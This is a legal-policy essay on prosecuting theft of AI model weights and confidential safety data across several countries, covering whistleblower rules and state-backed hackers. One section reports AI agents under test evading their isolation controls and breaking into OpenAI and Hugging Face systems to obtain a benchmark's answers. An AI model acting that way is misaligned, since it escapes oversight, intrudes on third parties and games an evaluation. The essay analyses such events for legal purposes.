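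Stealing weights is still a crime in Taiwan because the ordinary Trade Secrets Act defines trade secrets broadly. The maximum sentence is five years, or ten if the thief intends to use the secret abroad. The National Security Act's overseas-use offence also has a ten-year maximum, so adding weights to that Act's list would mainly raise the minimum sentence for overseas use from one year to three, and allow up to 12 years for someone who acted for a foreign state.

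### The TSMC case

Taiwan's first conviction of a company under the amended act concerned the 2-nanometre manufacturing process of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for the marketing department of the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking equipment to TSMC. Chen wanted to help Tokyo Electron win more orders for the new process, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

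In August 2023 Chen met a former colleague, Wu Ping-chun, in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters. Wu opened a file of secrets about the 2-nanometre process on his work laptop, according to the court's summary in Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft*. Chen photographed and copied material and passed it on, Courthouse News' *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* reports. The new offences took effect four months after that meeting, so the convictions under the National Security Act presumably rest on later acts. A government that added AI models to such a list after a theft would have the same difficulty prosecuting that theft.

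By early August 2025, prosecutors had arrested six people and Tokyo Electron had dismissed an employee, according to Fortune (2025). Later that month, prosecutors indicted Chen, Wu and another TSMC engineer, Ko Yi-ping, and asked for prison terms of 14, nine and seven years. On 2 December they charged Tokyo Electron's subsidiary with failing to stop Chen, according to The New York Times' *Taiwan Invokes National Security Law to Protect TSMC Trade Secrets*. Two more individuals were defendants by the verdict on 27 April 2026. Taiwan News reports the following sentences.

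| Defendant | Position | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Former TSMC engineer, later at Tokyo Electron | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 2 years |
| Lu I-yin | Tokyo Electron employee | 10 months, suspended for three years |
| Tokyo Electron's subsidiary | Employer | Fine of NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), suspended for three years |

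The defendants could appeal. Ko's sentence is below the three-year minimum for the overseas-use offence, probably because the act allows lower sentences for people who confess during the investigation and throughout the trial.

The verdict came about eight months after the first indictment, compared with 22 months in Ding's case. Prosecutors did not have to argue that the technology was important enough, because a 2-nanometre process is plainly within the list's 14-nanometre limit. They also did not have to show that Tokyo Electron was working for the Japanese government. But the legislature had justified the law mainly as a defence against China, and the first company convicted under it was a private supplier from a friendly country. Rules that don't require a link to a hostile state are easier to enforce, but they also cover a good deal of ordinary commercial misconduct.

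### South Korea's lower mental element

Under South Korea's 2006 Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, the government maintains a list of more than 70 national core technologies in fields such as chips, displays and shipbuilding. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that technology protected by the act need not meet the legal tests for a trade secret, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

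South Korea uses its technology list in place of the trade-secret tests, which can make a prosecutor's job easier. The Taiwanese prosecutor Liu Yi-chun wants her own country to do the same. Prosecutors in Taiwan must prove both that the information was a trade secret and that it belonged to a listed core technology, which makes convictions harder, she told the Taipei Times (2023).

Amendments that took effect in July 2025 made the Korean offence easier to prove. Prosecutors now have to show only that the taker knew the technology would be used abroad, where previously they had to show that this was his purpose. An engineer who takes files to a job in Shanghai can no longer argue in his defence that he only wanted to advance his career. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for sending a core technology abroad from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion (about $4.5 million), and let courts award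 victims up to five times their losses, instead of three.

Earlier court outcomes suggest why the government wanted this. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, counted 33 first-instance judgments under the act in 2021. Courts acquitted the defendants in about 60% of these cases and imposed unsuspended prison terms in only two. The lobby had an interest in tougher enforcement, but by its figures, a list alone did not produce many convictions.

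AI models do not appear to be on the Korean list either. A thief who took a Korean developer's weights abroad would instead face up to 15 years in prison under a separate trade-secret law. That law uses a general definition and does require the owner to have kept the information secret.

### Japan, China and the European Union

Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act protects technical or business information that is useful, not publicly known and managed as a secret. Weights fit this definition, and the economy ministry accepted in its 2018 guidelines on AI contracts that trained parameters can qualify. The offence requires an intention either to gain wrongfully or to harm the owner. An activist who posted a model online to damage its developer would therefore be easier to convict in Japan than under the American theft offence, which requires an intended economic benefit. The maximum prison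 term is ten years, wherever the secret is used. Use abroad raises the maximum fine for a company from 500 million yen to 1 billion.

China added article 219-1 to its Criminal Law in 2021. It punishes anyone who steals, spies out, buys or unlawfully provides trade secrets for an institution, organisation or person outside the country. The recipient can be an ordinary foreign company, so a Chinese engineer who sold weights to a Californian start-up would commit the offence. The basic offence does not require proof that the owner suffered a particular loss. Chinese courts treat algorithms, data and computer programs as technical information that can be a trade secret, so weights should qualify. If the authorities classified a model as a state secret, a person who gave it to foreigners could face life imprisonment under a different article.

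The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 gives member states a common definition of a trade secret, close to the American one, and common civil remedies such as injunctions and damages. It leaves criminal law to each country, and their laws differ widely. Germany punishes the theft of a trade secret with up to three years in prison, or five if the thief knows that someone will use it abroad. France allows up to 15 years for giving a foreign power or foreign company information that could harm the nation's fundamental interests, which include its scientific and economic potential. A prosecutor might be able to apply that offence to the weights of a leading French model, but would have to persuade a court that their loss could harm the nation and not just the company.

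### Job changes and research exchange

A broad offence may deter honest people from changing jobs or working with foreigners. In November 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors searched the homes of Lo Wei-jen, a former TSMC senior vice-president who had joined its American competitor Intel. Intel said it had no reason to believe the allegations. Even if no charge followed, the search could make other executives hesitate to make a similar move. Taiwan's legislature had heard this concern early on. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2022) accepted that the amendments were necessary for national security but warned that they might restrict people and companies in science and technology.

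In *Protection or Control?* (2023), law professor Chang Chung-hsin objects to the structure of Taiwan's law. He calls it a blank criminal law because officials decide what the crime covers by writing the list, and he thinks industry has too little say in that decision. He also argues that the two offences overlap. If someone takes chip technology to a new factory in the United States, American industry benefits, so a prosecutor could treat almost any use abroad as economic espionage. Defendants also lose one level of appeal because these cases start in a specialised court and go straight from there to the Supreme Court. But Liu warned in her 2022 study of economic espionage that proving foreign involvement would be too hard. Her worry seems more realistic, because although Chang's example shows how widely a court could read the law, in practice a prosecutor still needs evidence that the taker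 acted for the foreign body.

The legal scholar Chao Tsui-wen (2022) responds to the charge of vagueness by arguing that the legislature gave officials clear enough limits for the delegation to be lawful. The rules for recognising core technologies also provide for a review council of 21 to 27 members, including academics and industry experts, and the government publishes proposed changes for comment. But the council mostly addresses the complaint about who writes the list, and an engineer reading the list may still not know what it covers. An official told 聯合新聞網 that the latest draft would not disclose too much detail, because the technologies involve companies' secrets, and that ministries would help decide what falls within them. A list entry for AI models could be more precise, for instance by covering unpublished weights from training runs above a stated size.

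Britain's general definition creates uncertainty for universities. The University of Cambridge's *National Security Act 2023* warns that the act could affect research, collaboration and commercialisation, and the university has approved guidance for staff with partners abroad. A researcher could commit the offence without knowing that a foreign partner was acting for its government, if they ought to have realised it. However, sharing is lawful if whoever is entitled to decide has agreed to it, and the Attorney General must consent to a prosecution. A university can therefore remove most of the risk by setting out in writing what its researchers may share. This is harder for an AI safety researcher who works with several companies' confidential results, because each company would have to agree.

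In February 2025 a Tokyo court convicted Quan Hengdao, a Chinese scientist at a Japanese national research institute, of emailing secret data on fluorine compounds to a Chinese company, and gave him a suspended sentence of two and a half years. Prosecutors did not have to link the company to the Chinese state.

South Korean law has also made it harder to find out about hazards. Under a 2019 amendment, public bodies may disclose information about national core technologies only if doing so would not harm national security or the economy. Banolim, a group that supports sick semiconductor workers, objected that this could hide which chemicals those workers had been exposed to.

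## Confidential safety data: who holds it, who may disclose it, and what happens when it is taken

A developer can keep a model's weights to itself, but it has to share some of what it knows about the model's dangers. Outside testers need its safety records, and regulators in California and the European Union now ask for parts of them. The public also has an interest in knowing about the dangers, much as the Korean chip workers had in knowing which chemicals they handled. The disclosure rules depend on who holds a copy of the records.

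| Holder | What it may have | Main rule against disclosure | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full test records, lists of working attacks | Trade-secret law and employment contracts | Up to 10 years in prison for theft |
| Outside evaluator | Test answers, results for unreleased models | Its contract with the developer, and trade-secret law | Damages, or prison for theft |
| US federal agency | Its own test results, companies' submissions | 18 U.S.C. 1905 | Up to 1 year in prison and loss of the job |
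| California's Office of Emergency Services | Risk summaries, incident reports | Senate Bill 53 | None in the bill for an official who leaks |
| EU and national authorities | Technical documents, evaluation results | Article 78 of the EU AI Act | Left to staff rules and national law |
| Hosting platform | Datasets that customers upload | Its contracts, and computer-intrusion law against outsiders | Up to 5 years in prison for an intruder |

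Evaluators can hold very sensitive material. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI worked with two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). The assessment almost certainly required confidential records. Someone at such a group who sold the records to a competitor could face the same theft charge as a developer's employee who did the same. But a small non-profit could not pay for the damage, so a developer may prefer to show evaluators the most hazardous material on its own machines.

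### Federal officials and public-records requests

Section 1905 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*) makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose, without legal authority, what they learn at work about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or "style of work". Offenders also lose their jobs. Because the list goes beyond trade secrets, it could cover a developer's account of how its safety team works even if that account had no market value. Prosecutors must prove that the official knew a policy, regulation or law forbade the disclosure, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived page of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual.

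The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the US government, is part of the Commerce Department, so section 1905 binds its employees. The section also binds private-sector staff assigned to an agency under one federal exchange scheme, but it does not mention ordinary contractors. Prosecutions are rare. *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from TRAC, a Syracuse University project that tracks federal cases, showed two in fiscal year 2026, as of August. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue to enforce section 1905, although they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information.

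Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but its exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Public Citizen v. FDA* (1983), a consumer group sought manufacturers' studies of the safety of lenses implanted in the eye. The federal appeals court in Washington defined trade secrets narrowly for public-records purposes and held that the health and safety data did not qualify. It also held that the data were commercial, because the manufacturers needed them to get their products approved. An AI developer that gives an agency its hazard tests could similarly argue that they are commercial information.

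An exemption normally allows an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to. However, the same court held in 1987 that section 1905 covers at least everything in exemption 4, so an official who releases such material may be committing a crime. The Justice Department's manual describes a "wide divergence of views" on how the two laws interact.

In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence for a civil servant or government contractor to disclose official information without authority if the disclosure results in a crime or is likely to. A tester at Britain's AI Security Institute who leaked a list of attacks on a model could therefore be guilty if criminals were likely to use it, regardless of its commercial value.

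### Confidentiality in California and the European Union

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their own models. The office must limit access to these summaries to staff with "a specific need to know" and protect them from intruders. California's public-records law does not apply to the summaries, to reports of serious incidents or to reports from employees.

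The bill restricts disclosure within government less. The office and the state attorney general may send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the bill sets no rules for the recipients. California separately makes it a misdemeanour for officials to sell confidential information, but this would not cover an official who leaks it on principle.

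SB 53 also requires developers to publish some safety documents, but lets them redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe what it redacted and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Because public safety is a separate ground for redaction, a developer can withhold a test result that would be dangerous to publish without claiming that the result has commercial value.

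Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act, including outside bodies that certify products, to keep what they learn confidential. This is meant to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it. California's SB 53 sets no date for deletion, so the state's collection of risk summaries could become a more attractive target every quarter. Villasenor made a similar complaint about President Biden's reporting rule.

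### Whether safety data is a trade secret

Most American rules on theft depend on whether the data has independent economic value because it is secret. This requirement is easy to meet. Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* quotes the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, an influential summary of American case law, which requires an advantage over others "that is more than trivial". The Iowa Supreme Court has asked whether the information would be useful to a competitor and would take money, time and effort to duplicate.

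Unpublished test answers should meet trade secret law's requirement that information have economic value because it is secret. Experts charge a good deal to write hard problems, and a competitor that trained its model on the answers could advertise an inflated score. Records of safeguards that failed should usually meet the requirement too, since they would save a competitor from repeating the experiments.

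It is harder to tell whether a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards qualifies as a trade secret. A competitor could gain some advantage by testing its own model with the list, but many of the prompts may work only on the model they were written for, and they lose their value when the developer fixes the flaws. The people who would pay most for the list may be criminals, and a court might not count their demand as economic value. In 1986 the Ninth Circuit held that the Church of Scientology's confidential scriptures were not trade secrets because their value was spiritual rather than commercial. A judge could reason similarly about a list whose secrecy mainly protects the public.

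Sprankling interprets economic value more broadly and suggests that even an AI-designed biological weapon might qualify as a trade secret, because its owner could invest in drug companies that would gain business if someone used the weapon. This fits the statute's wording, but it would be an odd reason for a court to protect the information.

The list might also fail to qualify as a trade secret because others could readily find the same prompts. Sprankling expects courts to consider what AI systems can discover, not just what people can. If a commercial model could produce most of the list in an afternoon, the developer might lose trade secret protection even though the list remained as dangerous as before.

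### Offences that do not depend on market value

Even if the list is a trade secret, section 1832 requires an intended economic benefit. Ding's case shows that a thief may get a short sentence if the victim has no provable loss. Prosecutors can still charge computer intrusion or secret recording, whatever the information is worth. Two other federal offences also cover some of these cases.

- Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p), a person who distributes information on making or using a weapon of mass destruction faces up to 20 years in prison if he intends that someone will use it for a violent federal crime. This could apply to the full record of a model's answers about pathogens.
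- Under 18 U.S.C. 641 it is a crime to steal government records or other things of value. The Justice Department's manual names this as an alternative to section 1905, but courts disagree about whether information alone is a "thing of value". In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that a health agency's confidential plans for new rules were not.

None of these fits a safety researcher who is allowed to read the list of prompts and posts it online out of anger at his employer, if the prompts help with fraud rather than weapons. The most likely charge would be under California's computer-crime law, as it would be for an activist employee who publishes weights.

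### What OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face

The best-documented taking of safety data so far was carried out by AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model was the main model involved.

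The models wanted the answers to a test, ExploitGym, and, according to KQED, reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing them. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". Intruders reached five customer datasets but did not affect Hugging Face's models, applications or software packages, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP.

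If the answers were a trade secret, Hugging Face may not have owned that secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets only the owner sue, and customers usually keep ownership of the datasets they store on a platform. Hugging Face could still sue over the intrusion into its computers.

### Looking for a guilty mind

Someone who tells an AI agent to steal a file is as guilty as someone who writes a program to do it, because the person intends the theft and the software is a tool. No one has shown that anyone at OpenAI gave such an instruction. The company described its agents as taking "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Criminal law applies to people and organisations, so a prosecutor cannot charge a model and would have to show that a person or organisation had the required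 intention.

The staff who ran the test would be hard to hold liable for computer intrusion, which requires intentional access. They gave the models hacking problems in an environment that was supposed to be closed, and they apparently did not know what was happening. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told that Hugging Face had already done so.

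Managers had more warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The behaviour first emerged in May, more than two months before the incident, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Failing to act might be reckless if a manager understood the risk and went ahead anyway. But the federal intrusion offence applies recklessness only to damage that follows an intentional break-in, so recklessly failing to prevent a break-in is not enough to commit it.

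Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind person must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Overlooking alerts would not meet that test, but switching them off to avoid seeing a break-in might.

A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of work and at least partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the federal appeals court in Boston let a jury combine what different employees knew. That approach might establish that OpenAI as a whole knew its tests were leaking, but not that it meant to enter Hugging Face's servers. A prosecutor also cannot easily treat the AI systems as OpenAI's legal agents, because the Restatement (Third) of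 Agency classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

The legal position changes once people know what the system has taken, because Section 1832 also covers possessing a trade secret while knowing that it was stolen. An employee who found the copied answers and used them to improve the next model could therefore be guilty, even though no human had planned the theft. Nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI did this.

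Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue for holding the people and companies behind AI systems to objective standards, such as reasonable care, instead of looking for intentions. It is then difficult to decide whose care was lacking. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the EU AI Act depends on the human actors involved having clear roles, an assumption that can easily fail when systems act on their own.

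### Investigations and California's lawsuit

By mid-November 2026, nobody was publicly known to face a criminal charge over the incident. The FBI declined to comment in July, according to Combs (2026) in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, but state officials have been more open about their inquiries. A group of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry in September, Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

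On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The unfair competition claim rests partly on the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices. Neither claim requires proof that anyone intended the break-in. Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable", which would help to show carelessness but would not prove the intent that a federal intrusion charge requires.

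The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI allegedly reported to the state as one violation, each defendant would pay about $200,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a much higher total. The state also wants orders changing how OpenAI works and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

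SGGP, citing NBC News, adds that OpenAI had made only 27 of those incidents public. If so, about two-thirds of its record of such failures was confidential safety data until investigators asked for it. An employee who wanted to tell the state earlier would have needed to know whether the law allowed it.

### When an insider may report a danger

Section 1833(b) of title 18 gives a person immunity under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Sprankling points out that this is too narrow, because a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law. Courts also recognise a privilege to disclose secrets that concern public health or safety, but it depends on the facts of each case, so an employee cannot know beforehand whether it applies.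 Sprankling proposes immunity for anyone who has reason to believe that an AI-related secret poses a significant risk to public health or safety and discloses it confidentially to a designated official.

SB 53 partly protects frontier developers' employees who work on the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not prevent these employees from reporting, or punish them for reporting, that it poses a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause and report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If she shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

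SB 53 also makes the federal immunity more useful, because breaking SB 53 is a violation of law. An engineer who tells the attorney general that her employer has lied about a catastrophic risk can rely on both. If the company has broken no law but its model is still dangerous, SB 53 protects her job, but the federal immunity does not clearly apply. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A flaw that helped thousands of people commit small frauds would probably not count.

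The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and former staff, and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It allows people to go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. Neither American law protects disclosures to the press.

Developers have good reason to fear this, because a journalist who receives the full record of a pathogen test has material that could help a murderer, and may store it on an ordinary laptop. The legislature accepted a version of this argument in SB 53, finding that disclosing the reports could threaten public safety. However, a warning rarely has to include the hazardous detail. If an official is told that a model gave working instructions, along with the date and test number, the official can act on that and then ask the developer for the record.

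### Separating theft from reporting

A statute can make protection depend on how the person got the material, how much she disclosed and to whom. The federal immunity does not excuse unlawful access, so an employee who breaks into a colleague's account to find evidence remains liable for the break-in. Similarly, under the EU directive, a person who reports information is not liable for obtaining it unless the way she obtained it was a crime in its own right.

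American law is less clear about how much a whistleblower may take. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken boxes of documents from its offices and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the federal immunity, but a Massachusetts judge refused to dismiss the case early because nothing yet showed which documents he had taken or what he meant to do with them. The judge also ordered him to return the documents. An AI safety researcher who copied a whole folder of test results would run the same risk, even if one page justified a report.

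Congress could make it a crime to take or disclose unpublished safety data without authority, knowing that this is likely to help someone commit a serious crime. Such an offence would follow Britain's approach and would not require proof of economic value. It could exempt a confidential report to a designated official who has a secure way to receive it, if the report contains no more than the warning requires. The exemption should cover outside evaluators, who may be the first to find a danger. SB 53 protects only employees, and an evaluator's contract with the developer may forbid any mention of the danger.

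## State-backed takers beyond the reach of the courts

When a foreign intelligence service copies an American developer's weights, prosecutors can often charge the people responsible, because a grand jury needs only probable cause and the accused can be abroad. Punishing them is much harder. In August 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against 17 Iranians over the theft of research from hundreds of universities, but none of them was in American custody, according to Help Net Security's *US charges 17 Iranian hackers over 31-terabyte academic data theft* (2026).

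A foreign state can interfere with every step needed to punish and deter a thief. The owner has to notice the theft, investigators have to identify the thief, and prosecutors have to gather proof they can use in open court. The court then needs custody of a defendant who has no immunity. Even a conviction deters only if the penalty outweighs what the thief gained.

### How a state blocks a prosecution

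State hackers have the time and skill to avoid detection. The security company Mandiant reported in *APT1* (2013) that a group it identified as a Chinese army unit kept access to its victims' networks for an average of 356 days. An intruder with that much time can copy a large file in small pieces, so the size of a model's weights is only a modest protection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, and the Iranians allegedly took about 31.5 terabytes over roughly four years.

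If the owner notices the theft, investigators compare the intruder's tools, servers and working hours with those in earlier attacks. This often points to a country, but prosecutors usually have to identify an individual. A state can also leave false clues. The Russian military hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics imitated North Korean malware, which misled some analysts at first.

Hired hackers make it harder to show which government, if any, was behind a theft. The Iranian defendants allegedly worked for the Mabna Institute, a Tehran company whose customers included universities and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. In Higher Ed Dive's *DOJ charges 17 in Iran-backed hacking campaign against US colleges, others*, Shmuel Gihon of the security firm Check Point calls this arrangement "the privatization of state espionage" and describes the Guard Corps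 as Mabna's main client.

An intelligence agency that knows who ordered a theft may be unwilling to reveal its source at trial. The other evidence is often on computers in the country that ordered the theft. Since 2018, Chinese law has forbidden anyone in China to give evidence for a foreign criminal case without official approval.

Most of these cases stop because the United States cannot get custody of the defendant. In *Crosby v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a federal court cannot try a defendant who is absent when the trial begins. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, Russia or Iran, and China does not extradite its own citizens to any country. A hacker who stays in his own country is therefore safe from an American trial, however strong the evidence against him.

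### The hacker's risk and the state's

A rough calculation shows how much the custody step matters. All the numbers in the table are invented, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Invented chance |
|---|---|
| The owner detects the theft | 0.5 |
| Investigators identify the hacker | 0.4 |
| Prosecutors obtain proof they can use in court | 0.6 |
| The authorities get custody | 0.02 |
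| The hacker has no immunity and the jury convicts | 0.9 |

Multiplying these gives a chance of punishment of about 0.002, or one in 460. Suppose the hacker would value a long prison term as a loss of $10 million, and his government pays him $50,000 for the job. His expected loss is about $21,600, so the deterrence condition fails. Perfect detection would double the expected loss to $43,200, still less than his pay. Raising the chance of custody from 2% to 5% instead would bring it to $54,000, just enough to make him refuse. The threat of prosecution therefore matters only to hackers who travel abroad.

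The state's position is different because its hacker is the one who goes to prison. Suppose the weights are worth $1 billion to the government, and losing a trained hacker would cost it $5 million. The theft would be worth ordering even if the government knew the hacker would be caught. A longer sentence barely changes this. It may make the next hacker more expensive to recruit, but an army can also order a soldier to do the work.

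A penalty can deter a state without an arrest, but it has to fall on the state or on something it values. If the owner has a 0.5 chance of detecting the theft and the United States then has a 0.8 chance of blaming the right government, the combined chance is 0.4. The penalty would therefore have to exceed $2.5 billion to outweigh a $1 billion gain from the theft. The trial of one hacker could not impose a cost that large, but sanctions might.

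Imprisoning a thief does not recover the copied information. Walter Liew went to prison for selling DuPont's pigment-making method to Chinese state-owned companies, but his sentence did not remove the method from their factories. Similarly, a ministry with stolen weights could keep running the model on its own computers throughout the hacker's trial.

The government therefore needs to be able to respond before a court reaches a verdict. Wasil and colleagues want formal plans and regular drills for emergencies that include a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's weights. Such a plan could include prosecution, but that would do little in the first weeks, when officials would most want to know what the thief could do with the model.

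### Halkbank and the immunity of foreign states

Under an old principle of international law, one state's courts do not judge another state. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 puts this principle into American law. It protects foreign governments, and companies they own directly, from most civil suits, with exceptions including one for commercial activity. For decades it was unclear whether the Act also protected them from prosecution.

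The question reached the Supreme Court in the case of Türkiye Halk Bankası, or Halkbank, which the United States indicted in 2019 for alleged sanctions evasion, money laundering and bank fraud. Turkey owns most of the bank, which denied the charges and claimed complete immunity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act*.

In *Turkiye Halk Bankasi A. S. v. United States* (2023), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act covers only civil cases and that the federal courts' general power to try crimes extends to state-owned defendants. According to SCOTUSblog's *Turkiye Halk Bankasi A.S. v. United States*, Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Alito, dissented in part. He would have applied the Act to prosecutions, but he thought its commercial exception would let this one proceed. On either view, state ownership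 alone does not protect a company from American prosecution.

The Supreme Court left open whether Halkbank had immunity under common law, the rules that judges developed before Congress passed the Act. The federal appeals court in New York decided in October 2024 that it did not, because the charges concerned commercial conduct. A year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the bank's appeal. State-owned defendants can still make other arguments, as Arnold & Porter's *The Supreme Court Removes Two Obstacles to the Criminal Prosecution* (2023) points out.

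### Fourteen years of litigation against Pangang

The main test of these rules in a trade-secret case involved the companies that bought from Liew. In 2012 the Justice Department charged Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned steelmaker, and three of its subsidiaries with economic espionage, alleging that they had tried to obtain DuPont's pigment-making method.

Prosecutors at first had trouble delivering the summons because the federal rules at the time required them to mail a copy to the company's last known address in the district, or to its main place of business elsewhere in the United States. A foreign company with no American address could therefore escape an American criminal case. The Pangang companies had no such address, so the judge threw out the attempts at service.

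An amendment to the rules closed this loophole on 1 December 2016. Prosecutors may now serve a company outside the United States by any means that gives it notice, without meeting the mailing requirement. In the Pangang case, they served the companies through their American lawyers, and in 2018 the Ninth Circuit declined to overturn that service. A Chinese AI company charged with stealing weights could therefore be validly summoned even if it had no US office. The judge could not arrest the company for ignoring the summons, but would have more leverage if it had money or customers in the United States.

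The companies then claimed immunity. They argued that they had acted at the behest of the Chinese government, according to an earlier report by Courthouse News. The prosecutors' economic espionage charges also depended on a link to the state, so the more strongly they tied the companies to the state, the more they seemed to support the immunity claim.

The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd* (2025) largely resolved this difficulty by upholding the trial judge's refusal to dismiss the charges. *Ninth Circuit Addresses Common Law Immunity from Criminal Prosecution* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2025) explains that the court found the four companies had no immunity because they did not perform governmental functions. State ownership alone does not make a company's business, such as producing pigment, a governmental function. *Foreign Sovereign Entities Should Heed 9th Circ.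 IP Ruling* (Boccuzzi and Yelovich, 2025) advises state-controlled companies to consider their activities as well as their ties to the state before relying on immunity.

An intelligence ministry would have a much stronger claim to immunity than Pangang, since spying for the state is plainly a governmental function. The law is less settled on whether its officers share that immunity when they steal business secrets, partly because officers who stay in their own country never ask an American court to decide. Spies accredited as diplomats have immunity under a separate treaty, so the United States can expel them but cannot try them unless their government agrees.

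Despite its victories over Pangang, the Justice Department never took the company to trial. On 13 July 2026 it dismissed the charges with prejudice, so it cannot bring them again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The law firm says criminal court is often "the hardest and most resource intensive place to obtain a result". The case left better rules on service and immunity for the next one, but a stolen model would be obsolete well before a case this long ended.

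### The 2014 charges and the Xi-Obama pledge

In May 2014, the United States charged serving foreign officers with hacking for the first time. A grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted five members of a Chinese army unit on 31 counts, including economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The alleged victims were the steelworkers' union and five companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel. China denied the allegations and withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues. None of the officers is publicly known to have appeared in an American court.

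In the summer of 2015, American officials indicated that they were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. That September, shortly before the sanctions were expected, President Xi Jinping visited Washington, where he and President Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

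The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. A ministry could copy model weights for its army and still claim to have kept the pledge, but not if it passed them to a domestic AI company. This distinction was fairly clear for steel and solar panels, but it is much less clear for a general-purpose model that can both write marketing copy and look for flaws in a power grid's software.

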